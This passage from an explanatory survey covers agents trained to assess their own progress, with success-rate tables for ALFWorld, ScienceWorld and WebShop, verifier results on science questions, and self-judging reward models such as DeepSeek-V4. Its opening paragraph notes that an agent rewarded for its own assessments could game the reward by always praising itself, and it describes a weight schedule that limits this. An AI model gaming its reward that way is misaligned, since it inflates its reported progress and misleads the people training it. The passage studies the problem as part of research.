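This invites the same leniency as in Soft-SVeRL. An ALFWorld task allows 50 actions, so an agent that always praised itself could collect 5 points, compared with 1 for completing the task. To limit this danger, Wang and colleagues change the labels' weight in the reward over a run of 100 training steps. The weight is zero for the first 40 steps, reaches its full value at step 50, and falls back to zero between steps 70 and 80. The agent learns to assess its progress before its assessments affect the reward, and it finishes by training on real success.

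The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over three models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters.

| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with the task's reward | 81.0 | 55.3 | 56.5 |
| The same, with assessments before each action | 88.3 | 61.5 | 67.7 |
| The same, with assessments also used as rewards | 94.0 | 64.2 | 71.6 |

The last two versions do the same work at inference, so the 3 to 6 point difference between them comes from using the judgments in training. The larger gain in the second row comes from both the guidance and writing more text before acting. Each action requires one extra short assessment, which takes far less compute than V1's tournament.

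The schedule matters. In a test on WebShop, the smallest model succeeded 56.3 percent of the time with the full schedule, 49.2 percent when its assessments were never rewarded, and 39.7 percent when they were rewarded from the start. Teaching the agent to assess from a larger model's examples before reinforcement learning also worked poorly, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the mismatch between those fixed examples and the agent's changing behavior.

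Wu and Raghunathan's verifier also helped with science questions. On questions that the 8-billion-parameter model had failed in all 32 attempts, accuracy was 1.5 percent with no verifier, 2.1 percent with an untrained one, and 21.0 percent with the trained one, so extra computation alone barely helped. A 235-billion-parameter model scored 8.0 percent without a verifier, though the questions were chosen because they were hard for the smaller model.

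### Tasks without a checkable result

All these agent tasks and science questions have outcomes that a program can check. There is much less evidence for conversation, advice or creative writing. RACE and the method in *EvoLM* (2026) come closest. Chen and colleagues trained RACE on 271,000 prompts that include ordinary dialogue, but its tests used benchmarks with known answers.

According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the policy acts as its own generative reward model on tasks that are hard to verify, and reinforcement learning improves its judging and writing together. DeepSeek says that this gives robust scores and needs few human labels, but it publishes no comparison with a separate reward model. It also doesn't say that the released model judges its answers to ordinary requests before users see them. That model was distilled from expert models that had been trained to judge, so it may not judge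 as well as they do.
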